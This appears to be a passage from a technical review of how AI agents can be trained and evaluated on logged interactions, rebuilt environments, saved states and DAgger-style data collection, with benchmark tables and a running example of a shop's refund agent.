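EnvACE improved on all three benchmarks without contact with an outside environment during training. It wrote the responses itself, so they could not have taught it new facts about real tools. The improvement probably came from practice at planning over many steps and from the reward. A 4-billion-parameter version benefited less. Its average over the three benchmarks rose only from 26.4 to 27.1, and its score on multi-turn function-calling tasks fell from 37.3 to 29.6.

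Simulator-8B did best on customer service, but much worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks. Its score on function-calling tasks with several turns fell from 42.1 to 1.5. That looks more like an agent that has learned one narrow format and can't use another, so inaccurate responses may not be the main cause. The result shows that improvement on a benchmark close to the training data can hide serious losses elsewhere.

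These transfer results support emulation as a way to teach general skills, such as calling tools correctly and carrying a plan through. They give much less support for using it to learn how people behave, because the customers in τ²-Bench are also language models. An emulator can give the shop's agent practice at requesting a photo and acting on the reply, but the shop would have to request photos from some real customers to find out whether the request is worth making.

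## Does rebuilding a working environment from logs close the gap?

Rebuilding closes part of the gap. A rebuilt environment can compute a response to an unrecorded action if the recordings contain enough evidence of the rule behind that response. Otherwise, the developer has to invent a rule or leave the action without effect. Tests on real phones show that agents can learn useful skills in such copies, especially if the developer checks the copies against the recordings, but those tests cover a limited set of tasks.

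### From recordings to rules

Trace2Env, the emulator in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, uses a model to propose each response during the run. A developer can instead interpret the logs once, before training, and turn the result into ordinary software.

Software of this kind can repeat a run exactly. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates environments for business tasks, uses this to replay and regrade runs. But a repeatable response can still be wrong, since a program that wrongly approves a $400 refund will approve it every time.

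Logs are also rarely enough to determine the exact rule. Suppose the log contains a $40 refund that went through at once and a $400 refund that went to a manager. A limit of either $50 or $300 would fit both cases. If an agent in training then issues a $150 refund, the rebuilt environment's response depends on which limit the developer chose.

### Rebuilding a coding workspace

*Terminal-Universe* rebuilds the workspaces of coding agents, which are the folders of files they worked in. It does this in three steps:

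1. A program goes through the recorded file operations in order and restores each file to the earliest version visible in the log. It leaves out files that the agent created, because they may contain the solution.
2. A language model reads the original task and adds what seems to be missing, such as source files, data, settings and software packages. Its instructions forbid it to solve the task.
3. The same model, in a separate role, inspects the workspace and keeps it only if a capable agent would have enough context to attempt the task.

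The result mixes evidence with invention.

| Part of the environment | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the recorded agent read | The log | Evidence |
| The rest of a file that the agent read only in part | The model | Invention that has to fit the visible part |
| Files that the agent never opened | The model | Invention, guided by the task and the other files |
| Operating system | The same version of Linux for every workspace | Assumption |
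| Original task | The user's recorded requests, which a model rewrites | Mostly evidence |
| New tasks and their tests | The model | Invention |

In workspaces built from terminal recordings, the second step raised the average number of files from 2.9 to 22.4, so the model invented almost nine-tenths of them. This step also raised the share of workspaces judged to have enough context for an agent to work on the task from 40.2% to 93.5%. The judging model never sees the original workspace, so these percentages don't measure how closely the rebuilt one resembles it. When the researchers inspected 30 completed workspaces, they found no solutions, but eight contained substantial files or code that the task didn't need.

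Invented files are probably less of a problem in a terminal than invented rules would be in the shop. The terminal runs real Linux and Python, so a new command gets a real response based on the files present. If an agent opens an unrecorded file, the terminal correctly displays its contents, although a model may have made them up. For the shop, the developer would have to infer the rules that determine the responses.

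The rebuilt workspaces were useful for training. The researchers had a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, solve the recovered tasks in them and trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B to imitate its solutions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, this raised the smaller model's score from 46.2% to 52.9%. Imitating the original recordings instead lowered it to 40.3%. Much of the difference between these two scores may come from the stronger teacher.

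A fairer test of the invented files kept the teacher and tasks the same but left the files out. The score was 48.7%, about four points lower than with the files, but scores without them varied by about 3.5 points between test runs. In the incomplete workspaces, the teacher often had to fix missing files before starting the task, so some of the training was about those repairs.

Terminal-Bench doesn't use the projects from the logs, so the gain shows that the model got better at terminal work in general, not that the rebuilt workspaces behave like the originals.

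### Repairing a workspace until the recording matches

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) checks a rebuilt workspace by repeating the recorded tool calls in it. It uses the workspaces to test, not train, coding agents on 129 tasks from real users.

Their system first restores the files visible in the log and has a model fill in the rest. It then starts the environment afresh, runs the recorded calls in order, and has the same model, in a separate role, compare each output with the recorded one. An identical output scores 1, and a completely different one scores close to 0. The replay score is the average over all n scored calls:

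replay score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here m₁ is the score of the first call, and so on. Low scores show where the workspace needs repair. For example, if the recorded agent used a software package before installing anything, the package must have been there from the start. If the agent installed it halfway through, the package should be missing until then. The system usually makes up to three attempts, and then a person checks the result.

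Repairs raised the average replay score from 0.82 to 0.92. Of 132 rebuilt environments, 119 scored at least 0.8. Since the repairs target the same calls that produce the final score, part of the increase in the average may reflect a better fit to those calls rather than a better copy overall. An environment can also score high despite a serious fault. If 39 of 40 calls match perfectly and the other fails completely, the score is 0.975, even if the failed call was the one that ran the project's tests.

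Even a perfect score doesn't measure accuracy on calls that aren't in the log, because different environments can reproduce the same log. If no operator ever tried a second refund on the same order, a rebuilt shop scores 1 whether it blocks or pays the second refund. A store of cached responses would also score 1, although it can't answer any new call.

Human reviewers can catch some faults that replay misses, because they also look at files that no recorded call depends on. In a separate check, reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces. But Shi and colleagues report that some tasks still lacked essential files after human review.

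### One model of the whole app

The phone apps that Wang and colleagues rebuild are a harder case, because the recordings contain only screens and actions, not the apps' code. Their system, Trace2World, combines all the recordings of an app into one description, called the app model, before it writes any software.

The app model lists the app's pages, its data and the facts that can change, such as the contents of a basket. It also contains rules of this form:

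page, control, action and condition → what changes, which page opens and what the user sees

Each rule has links to the recorded steps that support it.

Combining recordings requires deciding which differences between them matter. If the home page shows the city of Xi'an in one recording and Beijing in another, these could be two pages or one page with a changeable city. Trace2World treats them as one page, based on how they fit into the rest of the app. A task can then start with either city selected, and the same rules apply.

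Sometimes the same tap has different results in two recordings. Trace2World looks for something visible that explains the difference, such as the status of an order, and adds it to the rule as a condition. If it finds nothing, it records the conflict as unresolved and leaves the action out of the software. It doesn't choose the more common result, because that could be wrong in the cases where the condition matters.

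Language models then turn the supported rules into a browser version of the app. Controls without a supported rule stay visible, but tapping them changes nothing. This keeps the screen realistic without inventing behavior for those controls.

Finally, the system replays every recorded workflow. Each workflow is one complete task that a person carried out in the real app. A separate checker compares the replay with the original recording. If they differ, a repair agent may edit the software but not the app model, so it can't make a workflow pass by inventing a new rule. The system drops any workflow that still fails after three rounds of repair.

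About three-quarters of the 1,570 workflows passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after repairs. Of 1,884 repair edits, 233 broke a workflow that had passed before, so the system restarts every affected workflow from the beginning after each edit.

### The missing confirmation

A rebuilt app can reach the right final state in the wrong way. In Meituan, a Chinese app for deliveries and local services, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation message, and the setting changes only after the user confirms. In one rebuilt version, the tap turned quick pay off immediately.

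That version still passed a test of the final state, because quick pay was off at the end. An agent trained in it could learn to tap once and declare the task finished, though one tap on a real phone would leave quick pay on.

Wang and colleagues therefore compare each workflow with its recording in six ways. They ask whether:

- the run can reach the end
- the right pages and controls appear
- the starting state is correct and later changes persist
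- each action has the right effect
- the final state is correct
- the data match

They applied these checks to 200 workflows from ten apps. For comparison, they rebuilt the apps with their own versions of four other methods. The first gives the recordings directly to a coding agent. CUA-Gym has a model plan the app before writing it, and PhoneWorld works from common screen types and the transitions between them. GUI-GENESIS builds a separate site for each task.

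| Method | Workflows that reach the end | Workflows that pass all six checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with recordings | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| CUA-Gym with recordings | 50.4% | 19.9% |
| PhoneWorld-style | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| GUI-GENESIS-style | 94.8% | 59.8% |
| Trace2World | 98.0% | 91.1% |

Reaching the end is a weak test. GUI-GENESIS came close to Trace2World on that measure but passed all six checks much less often. Faults like the quick-pay one also appeared elsewhere. In the PhoneWorld-style apps, 14.3% of workflows passed a check of the final value even though an action along the way had the wrong effect, compared with 4.5% for Trace2World.

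A language model judged the checks, but people who reviewed the same runs agreed with its overall verdict 90% of the time and ranked the methods in the same order. A stronger model doesn't explain Trace2World's lead, because the other methods used GPT-5.5 throughout, while Trace2World used the older GPT-5.2 for everything except checking and repairs.

However, Trace2World built the apps from recordings that included all 200 workflows. The 91.1% therefore measures how faithfully the apps reproduce known behaviour, not how often they respond correctly to actions that nobody recorded.

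### Checking against the recordings or against itself

Developers often test generated software with generated tests, so a mistake in interpreting the recordings can enter both. If a model wrongly infers from the recordings that one tap disables quick pay, it may write software that does this and a test that checks for it.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether to accept a rebuilt app, using otherwise the same recordings and construction steps. Source validation compares the app with the original recordings, while self-validation uses tests that a model generated from the app model. They then trained an agent in each set of apps, with the same tasks and amount of training, and tested both agents on 100 tasks in the rebuilt apps and on real phones.

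| | Source validation | Self-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows that pass all six checks | 91.1% | 79.1% |
| Gain in the rebuilt apps | 16.7 points | 17.7 points |
| Gain on real phones | 15.7 points | 9.7 points |
| Share of the gain that carried over | 94.0% | 54.7% |
| Attempts that passed only in the rebuilt apps | 10.0% | 18.3% |

Self-validation looked slightly better in the rebuilt apps, but its agent improved much less on real phones. The six-point difference on phones had a standard deviation of one point across three training runs. Most of the difference came from attempts that the rebuilt apps accepted but the real apps didn't.

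A separate test by Wang and colleagues helps explain why the recordings matter. They gave a model 400 runs to review, half of which had faults that people had already identified. The model found 43.2% of the faults without the recordings and 68.4% with them, and it also raised fewer false alarms when it had them. More detailed instructions on how to compare the runs with the recordings increased the share of faults found to 86.0%.

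The phone test is good evidence that training in carefully checked copies can carry over to real apps, but only for tasks like those in the test. All 20 apps had also supplied training tasks. Half of the test tasks were recorded workflows with new details, such as a different product, and further training raised an agent's score on these from 54.0% to 73.3%. The other half were new workflows, on which its score rose from 30.7% to 44.0%. The test also excluded tasks that couldn't be reversed.

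The same agent improved from 47.2% to 58.3% on AndroidDaily, a benchmark of 235 tasks in live apps. On apps that supplied none of its training tasks, it improved from 39.2% to 52.8%, but Wang and colleagues measured this only in rebuilt versions of those apps.

The share of the gain that carries over can also overstate a copy's accuracy, because if the copy is too easy by the same amount before and after training, the error cancels out. Before training, 11.3% of the model's attempts passed only in the rebuilt apps. After the full training, 10.7% still did, even though 87.5% of the improvement carried over to real phones.

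### Routes that nobody recorded

Unlike a fixed transcript, a rebuilt app can accept new combinations of recorded steps. Suppose one operator checks the policy and then looks up an order, while another looks up the order and then issues a refund. In the rebuilt app, an agent can take all three actions in sequence, even though no single recording contains all three.

Trace2World rewards the agent for the final state, with partial credit for completed parts of the task, so an agent that reaches the same result by a different route gets the same reward. This is an advantage over methods that require each action to match the log.

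Wang and colleagues examined 611 attempts that reached the end of a task by a route missing from the recordings. They judged 486 of them (80%) to be equivalent to recorded behaviour. Of these, 402 used routes that already worked, and for the other 84 the system added the missing code from steps the app model already supported. The remaining 125 routes were ambiguous, invalid or unresolved, and stayed unsupported.

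This shows that rebuilding can go well beyond the recorded paths. But the researchers judged the routes by what the recordings supported, not by trying each one in the real app. They also counted only the 611 attempts that reached the end. An attempt that depended on a control that did nothing probably failed, so it wasn't counted. The 80% therefore doesn't estimate how many good unrecorded routes the rebuilt apps support.

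When Wang and colleagues increased the recordings for ten apps from 100 to 290, the number of supported routes rose from 270 to 512. The share of workflows that passed all six checks fell only slightly, from 92.6% to 91.1%. But extra recordings can't add a rule for a control that nobody used in any of them.

### What an inert control teaches

Leaving a control inert avoids inventing an effect, but the agent still sees that nothing happens when it uses the control. If the control works in the real app, that result is wrong, and the counterfactual gap is everything the real control would have done.

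During a run in Trace2World, the software responds only to controls that belong to the current task. If the agent tries any other control, it receives a message that the control is not interactive, and the attempt uses up a step. This can happen even when the app model contains a rule for that control.

The effect on training depends on the agent's plan. An agent that taps an inert control and then takes a supported route can still earn the full reward. Tasks based directly on recordings allow 30 steps, and known solutions to comparable test tasks take a median of nine steps, so one wasted tap rarely matters. But if the whole plan depends on the inert control, the attempt fails and training makes that plan less likely. Training therefore still favours recorded routes, though less strongly than when the agent has to match every recorded action.

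An agent may also learn from inert controls that stray taps are harmless. On a real phone, tapping an unfamiliar button could place an order or send a message. In the rebuilt app, the same tap only wastes a step, so the agent has little reason to be careful. The phone test excluded irreversible actions, so it could not detect the most serious mistakes of this kind. Wang and colleagues don't report whether their agents became less cautious.

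The reported share of test attempts that ended with the agent repeating an action without effect fell from 16.1% to 8.5% after training. This is useful when a button really does nothing, but it could be a disadvantage if the agent also gives up on working buttons that are slow to respond. The test in rebuilt apps doesn't show whether it does.

If the shop's software has a "request photo" button that no operator ever pressed, a version rebuilt from the logs would show the button, but pressing it would do nothing. However long the agent practised there, it would not learn that some customers would send a photo.

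## Which ways of collecting and using logs narrow the gap?

The remedies with the best evidence give the agent real responses at some point, either by restarting it from saved states or by collecting new runs in situations it reaches itself. Better records and some random variation also help, because they let developers answer more questions later. But no way of scoring a fixed log can supply the response to an action that nobody took, such as a customer's reply to a photo request that was never sent.

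### Recording more than the transcript

A log is more useful if it includes the probability of each action, which importance weighting requires. A language model calculates these probabilities anyway, so saving them only adds one number per token to the log, but they are hard to recover later. In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) reused a teacher model's runs without its probabilities. They had to substitute estimates from a second model trained to imitate the teacher, and they say this substitute needs more study. Probabilities aren't available from some models, so in *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could test a method that needs them on only one of their five models.

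Human operators don't choose actions with known probabilities, but the shop can set those probabilities by randomising some choices. For example, a computer could pick one in ten low-value damage claims at random, and operators would ask those customers for a photo before refunding. With 2,000 claims, that gives about 200 photo requests, enough to measure a 90% success rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. If a new policy always asks for a photo but otherwise acts like the operators, the largest importance weight is 1 / 0.1 = 10. Randomising four steps in the same way could produce weights of 10,000, so it is better to randomise one chosen step.

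Randomisation is safe only if either choice would be acceptable, so the log still won't cover actions that the shop considers too risky to try. Yahoo's randomised front page showed that the approach works well for single decisions. Extending it to agents that take many steps is reasonable.

Developers should also keep failed runs, since a log of only successes can make a risky action look certain to work. *LLM4Cov* (2026) cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that discarding failures leaves too many easy cases in the data. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to develop research hypotheses. They leave known failed actions in the text the model reads but exclude them from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the model can learn what to do after a failure without learning to produce one.

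### Saving a state the agent can return to

A transcript contains what the agent saw, while a restorable state lets the developer restart the software from that point. Suppose the shop saves such a state just before the refund, including the order database, the agent's text so far and a test version of the payment system. The developer can then find out:

- whether the payment system would accept a partial refund
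- whether a second refund on the same order would go through
- what the delivery record would have shown if the agent had opened it
- how the order's status would change if the agent pressed "request photo"

The saved state doesn't include the customer, so pressing the button would show that the shop's software sends the request, but not whether this customer would have answered it. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* that a restored environment may not behave identically if it depends on external services. Restoring the shop's database also wouldn't reverse a transfer that a real bank had already made, so the shop needs a test version of the payment system.

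A complete copy includes both the files and the running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, a program may still hold contents in memory that are no longer in the files. In their measurements, two existing systems that save both took about a second to save a state and about half a second to restore one. DeltaBox stores only what changed since the last copy, and takes about 11 milliseconds to save and 2 to restore. Liu and colleagues avoid saving running programs by forbidding the agent to leave any running between turns.

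In *SPROUT*, the agent attempts each coding task twice from the beginning, then continues three times from a saved state in each attempt. If both first attempts fail, the agent's own model reviews them together with the test results and writes a new next action for each continuation. The table compares the trained agent with one trained by ordinary GRPO on eight attempts from the beginning of each task.

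| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

SPROUT did better on all three, and each training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77. But restoring states may not be the main reason. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks in one attempt. Returning to saved states raised this to 85.8% with a suggested next action, but only to 49.6% without one. The version without suggestions also made fewer continuations (183 versus 325), which may explain some of the difference. The suggestions drew on test results that an agent wouldn't normally see.

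### Replaying the start of a run and continuing live

If the log contains no saved states, a developer can sometimes recreate one by repeating the recorded actions. Prefix-GRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, does this in four steps:

1. A model trained to imitate the teacher reads each teacher run. The system picks up to three points where this model's uncertainty about the next token changes most.
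2. The system restarts the environment and repeats the teacher's actions up to one of these points. It keeps the point only if the resulting observation matches the log.
3. The student continues from there in the environment, in eight separate attempts. Each attempt earns a reward based on the task.
4. GRPO updates the student's own actions. A second term in the loss makes the teacher's earlier actions, the prefix, more likely too.

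After the restart point, every action gets a computed response, unlike in ReOPD, which never carries out the student's action. Before that point, training still favours the log. The strength of the second term is

prefix weight = |average advantage of the student's continuation|

The absolute value removes the minus sign, so a continuation that did worse than its group strengthens the teacher's prefix as much as one that did better by the same amount. Wang and colleagues intend this to keep the student close to the teacher, and say it should not count as credit for good actions. In the shop example, if the restart point came after the refund, the student could no longer try asking for a photo first, and the second term would reinforce the refund.

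Tests of the method used the small model Qwen3-1.7B and covered crafting items (TextCraft), moving through a grid (BabyAI) and doing household tasks (ALFWorld). The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts per task.

| Environment | GRPO from the start of each task | Replayed prefix, updating only the student's actions | Prefix-GRPO | Imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 64.9% | 66.3% | 81.6% | 86.6% |
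| BabyAI | 93.5% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| ALFWorld | 63.6% | 52.6% | 70.3% | 74.3% |

Starting from replayed prefixes didn't help much by itself, and on ALFWorld the agent did worse than with ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement came from also training on the teacher's actions. Imitating the teacher first and then practising whole tasks gave a higher average in all three environments.

Prefix-GRPO solved the most tasks at least once in eight attempts (96.0%, 100% and 94.5%), but its lead over the next-best method was never more than two tasks, and most of the results come from a single training run. The method also needs an environment that responds consistently when restarted. In TextCraft, 84% of the chosen points passed the check in step 2.

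Chai and colleagues provide better evidence for continuing live. Their agents operate phone and computer apps, starting from saved states in an expert's successful runs. If an agent can already do part of a task, it starts near the end. The starting point moves earlier whenever the agent succeeds often enough, until it can do the whole task from the beginning. Restoring a state took about 3 seconds, compared with 11 to 16 seconds for repeating ten recorded steps.

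On new tasks, the full method succeeded in 50.2% of attempts in the phone environment, compared with 47.7% for ordinary GRPO. In the computer environment, it succeeded in 57.9%, compared with 45.8%. It also needed 56 to 61% less interaction with the environment. The first stage of training rewards only actions that match the expert's, so it penalises other good routes. Later stages score the outcome of the task, so those routes can also be rewarded.

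### Leaving unanswered steps out of the loss

Some runs will still reach a point where the replay has no response. Scoring these runs zero treats missing evidence as failure. A developer can instead leave the steps the log doesn't cover out of the loss, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

Suppose the shop's agent makes eight attempts at a ticket. Five use only actions that the replay has responses for, and three of those five succeed. The other three attempts ask for a photo and get no response. The table shows the GRPO advantages under each treatment, and what they would be if the agent could ask real customers and all three requests succeeded. The last column is the sum of the advantages for the three photo requests.

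| Treatment of the photo requests | Each logged-route success | Each logged-route failure | Each photo request | Total push on photo requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −2.32 |
| Leave them out | +0.82 | −1.22 | none | 0 |
| Real responses, all successful | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +1.73 |

Leaving photo requests unscored removes the false penalty, but they must also be left out of the group average. If the average still counts them as zeros, the five other attempts have a combined advantage of +2.32. Training then makes the logged route more likely, and therefore photo requests less likely, even though they are unscored.

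The new bias is that training never reinforces unscored routes, even good ones such as photo requests, which would become more common if the agent trained with real customers. Training also never penalizes harmful actions that aren't in the log.

Developers already leave parts of runs out of the loss for other reasons. Liu and colleagues do so to avoid counting the beginning shared by several successful continuations more than once. This shows that the technique is practical, but not whether omitting unanswered steps produces a better agent than scoring them zero. The arithmetic gives good reason to expect an improvement when many off-log actions are valid.

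### Collecting new runs with the new policy

A more lasting remedy is to deploy the new policy, log what happens and train again. The idea goes back to DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an imitation method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment, sometimes with the expert taking over.
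2. The expert gives the action they would have taken in every situation that came up.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains the learner again.

The learner therefore gets advice on situations that its own mistakes lead to. This can avoid the worst case for plain imitation, where the bound on mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, DAgger's extra cost compared with the expert over H steps is at most

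uHε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate that the best available policy achieves on the situations collected over all rounds, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as H, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. A refund to the wrong person's account could be such a mistake. The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uH.

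A robotics experiment shows that this benefit doesn't come only from having more data. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a policy trained on 111,555 examples from the expert's own runs succeeded 78.8% of the time, while a policy trained with three rounds of DAgger on the same number of examples succeeded 90.7% of the time.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to coding agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher is randomly chosen to act, and the teacher acts less often as training continues. The actions run in a working coding environment, and the student learns from the teacher's choice at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a student with 8 billion parameters solved 29.8% of tasks, compared with 23.4% after plain imitation and 26.2% after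 live on-policy distillation. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3%, compared with 22.9% after imitation and 23.4% after distillation.

These results fit the theory. When the 4-billion-parameter students acted alone, the one trained by plain imitation at first became more like the teacher but later drifted away, while the one trained with DAgger stayed close.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, use a simpler version of DAgger. The student starts a coding task, and an expert model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. The researchers keep the run only if the final code passes the tests, and train only on the expert's part. They report relative improvements of 13 to 14% over plain imitation on SWE-bench Verified. The method lacks DAgger's guarantee, but because the expert finishes each run,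 the tests can filter out bad corrections.

As with ReOPD, neither version teaches the student to ask for photos if the expert never does. The shop has to log real outcomes to find out whether asking is worthwhile. If its new agent asks for a photo on 5% of 1,000 tickets, the next log will contain 50 such requests and what the customers did next. But if replay training has already eliminated photo requests, the next log will contain none, so repeated collection may also need some randomisation.

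In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong and colleagues use old logs between rounds to diagnose failures and screen changes to how their research agents work together. To judge an alternative action, they require either a recorded continuation or a new run from a compatible saved state. By this rule, the shop could replay an immediate refund, but it would need a new run to test asking for a photo first, and that run would need a real customer if the question is how customers respond.

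After two rounds of training, the average quality of the model's hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39, as judged by another language model. That result covers the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. The share of episodes in which the agents started a new line of research fell from 21.7% to 5.0%, and the novelty score fell from 4.87 to 4.58. New rounds of logging therefore don't automatically make an agent explore more widely, though developing existing ideas may have been the better choice here.

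The coding experiments took place in test environments, where a bad action harms nobody. Running the same loop with real customers is a reasonable next step, but each round exposes them to behaviour the shop has not yet observed.

### Checking how much of the replay is real

Developers can report what share of responses was recorded, emulated by a model or missing. Suppose 250 four-step runs need 1,000 responses, of which 820 are recorded, 130 emulated and 50 missing. If the emulated and missing responses are spread at random, about 45% of runs (0.82⁴) rely entirely on recorded responses, so the report should include figures for whole runs as well as steps. It should also break the figures down by type of action, because all 50 missing responses might be replies to photo requests.

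The share of missing responses can fall because the log has improved or because the agent has stopped trying anything new. Running the untrained agent on the same log helps distinguish the two, since its share will fall only if the log has improved.

Coverage figures also depend on the matching rule and the agent, so they are hard to interpret unless both are stated. Liu and colleagues checked how many of 248 coding runs could resume from a state already in storage. Only 0.8% could if the whole history had to match, compared with 36.7% if only the files in the workspace had to match. Under the looser rule, the share was 47.8% for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and 23.2% for runs by Qwen.

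A high match rate doesn't guarantee useful training either. Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing restart points in TextCraft. The method with the highest replay success rate (85.1%) produced an agent that solved 90.8% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Their preferred method had a slightly lower replay success rate (84.0%), but its agent solved 96.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts.

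A more direct check is to run the same agent on the same tasks in replay and live, as Trace2World did with real phones. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 60 succeed in both, 15 only in replay, 5 only live and 20 in neither. Replay then overstates success by 10 percentage points (75% compared with 65%), with a standard error of about 4.4. Using different tasks for the two tests would raise the standard error to about 6.4. The paired test also identifies the 20 tasks on which the replay result was wrong, whereas the two averages show only a net difference of 10 tasks. This test is limited to tasks that are safe to run live, so it may miss the most dangerous errors.

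Snapshots need a similar check over time. The shop could record the same pages and database queries every month, then count how many responses changed and how many tasks now have a different correct answer. A shorter return period matters, but a new banner on the home page probably doesn't. Refreshing snapshots regularly is a sensible precaution where agents need current facts, though these counts don't show how much refreshing improves training.
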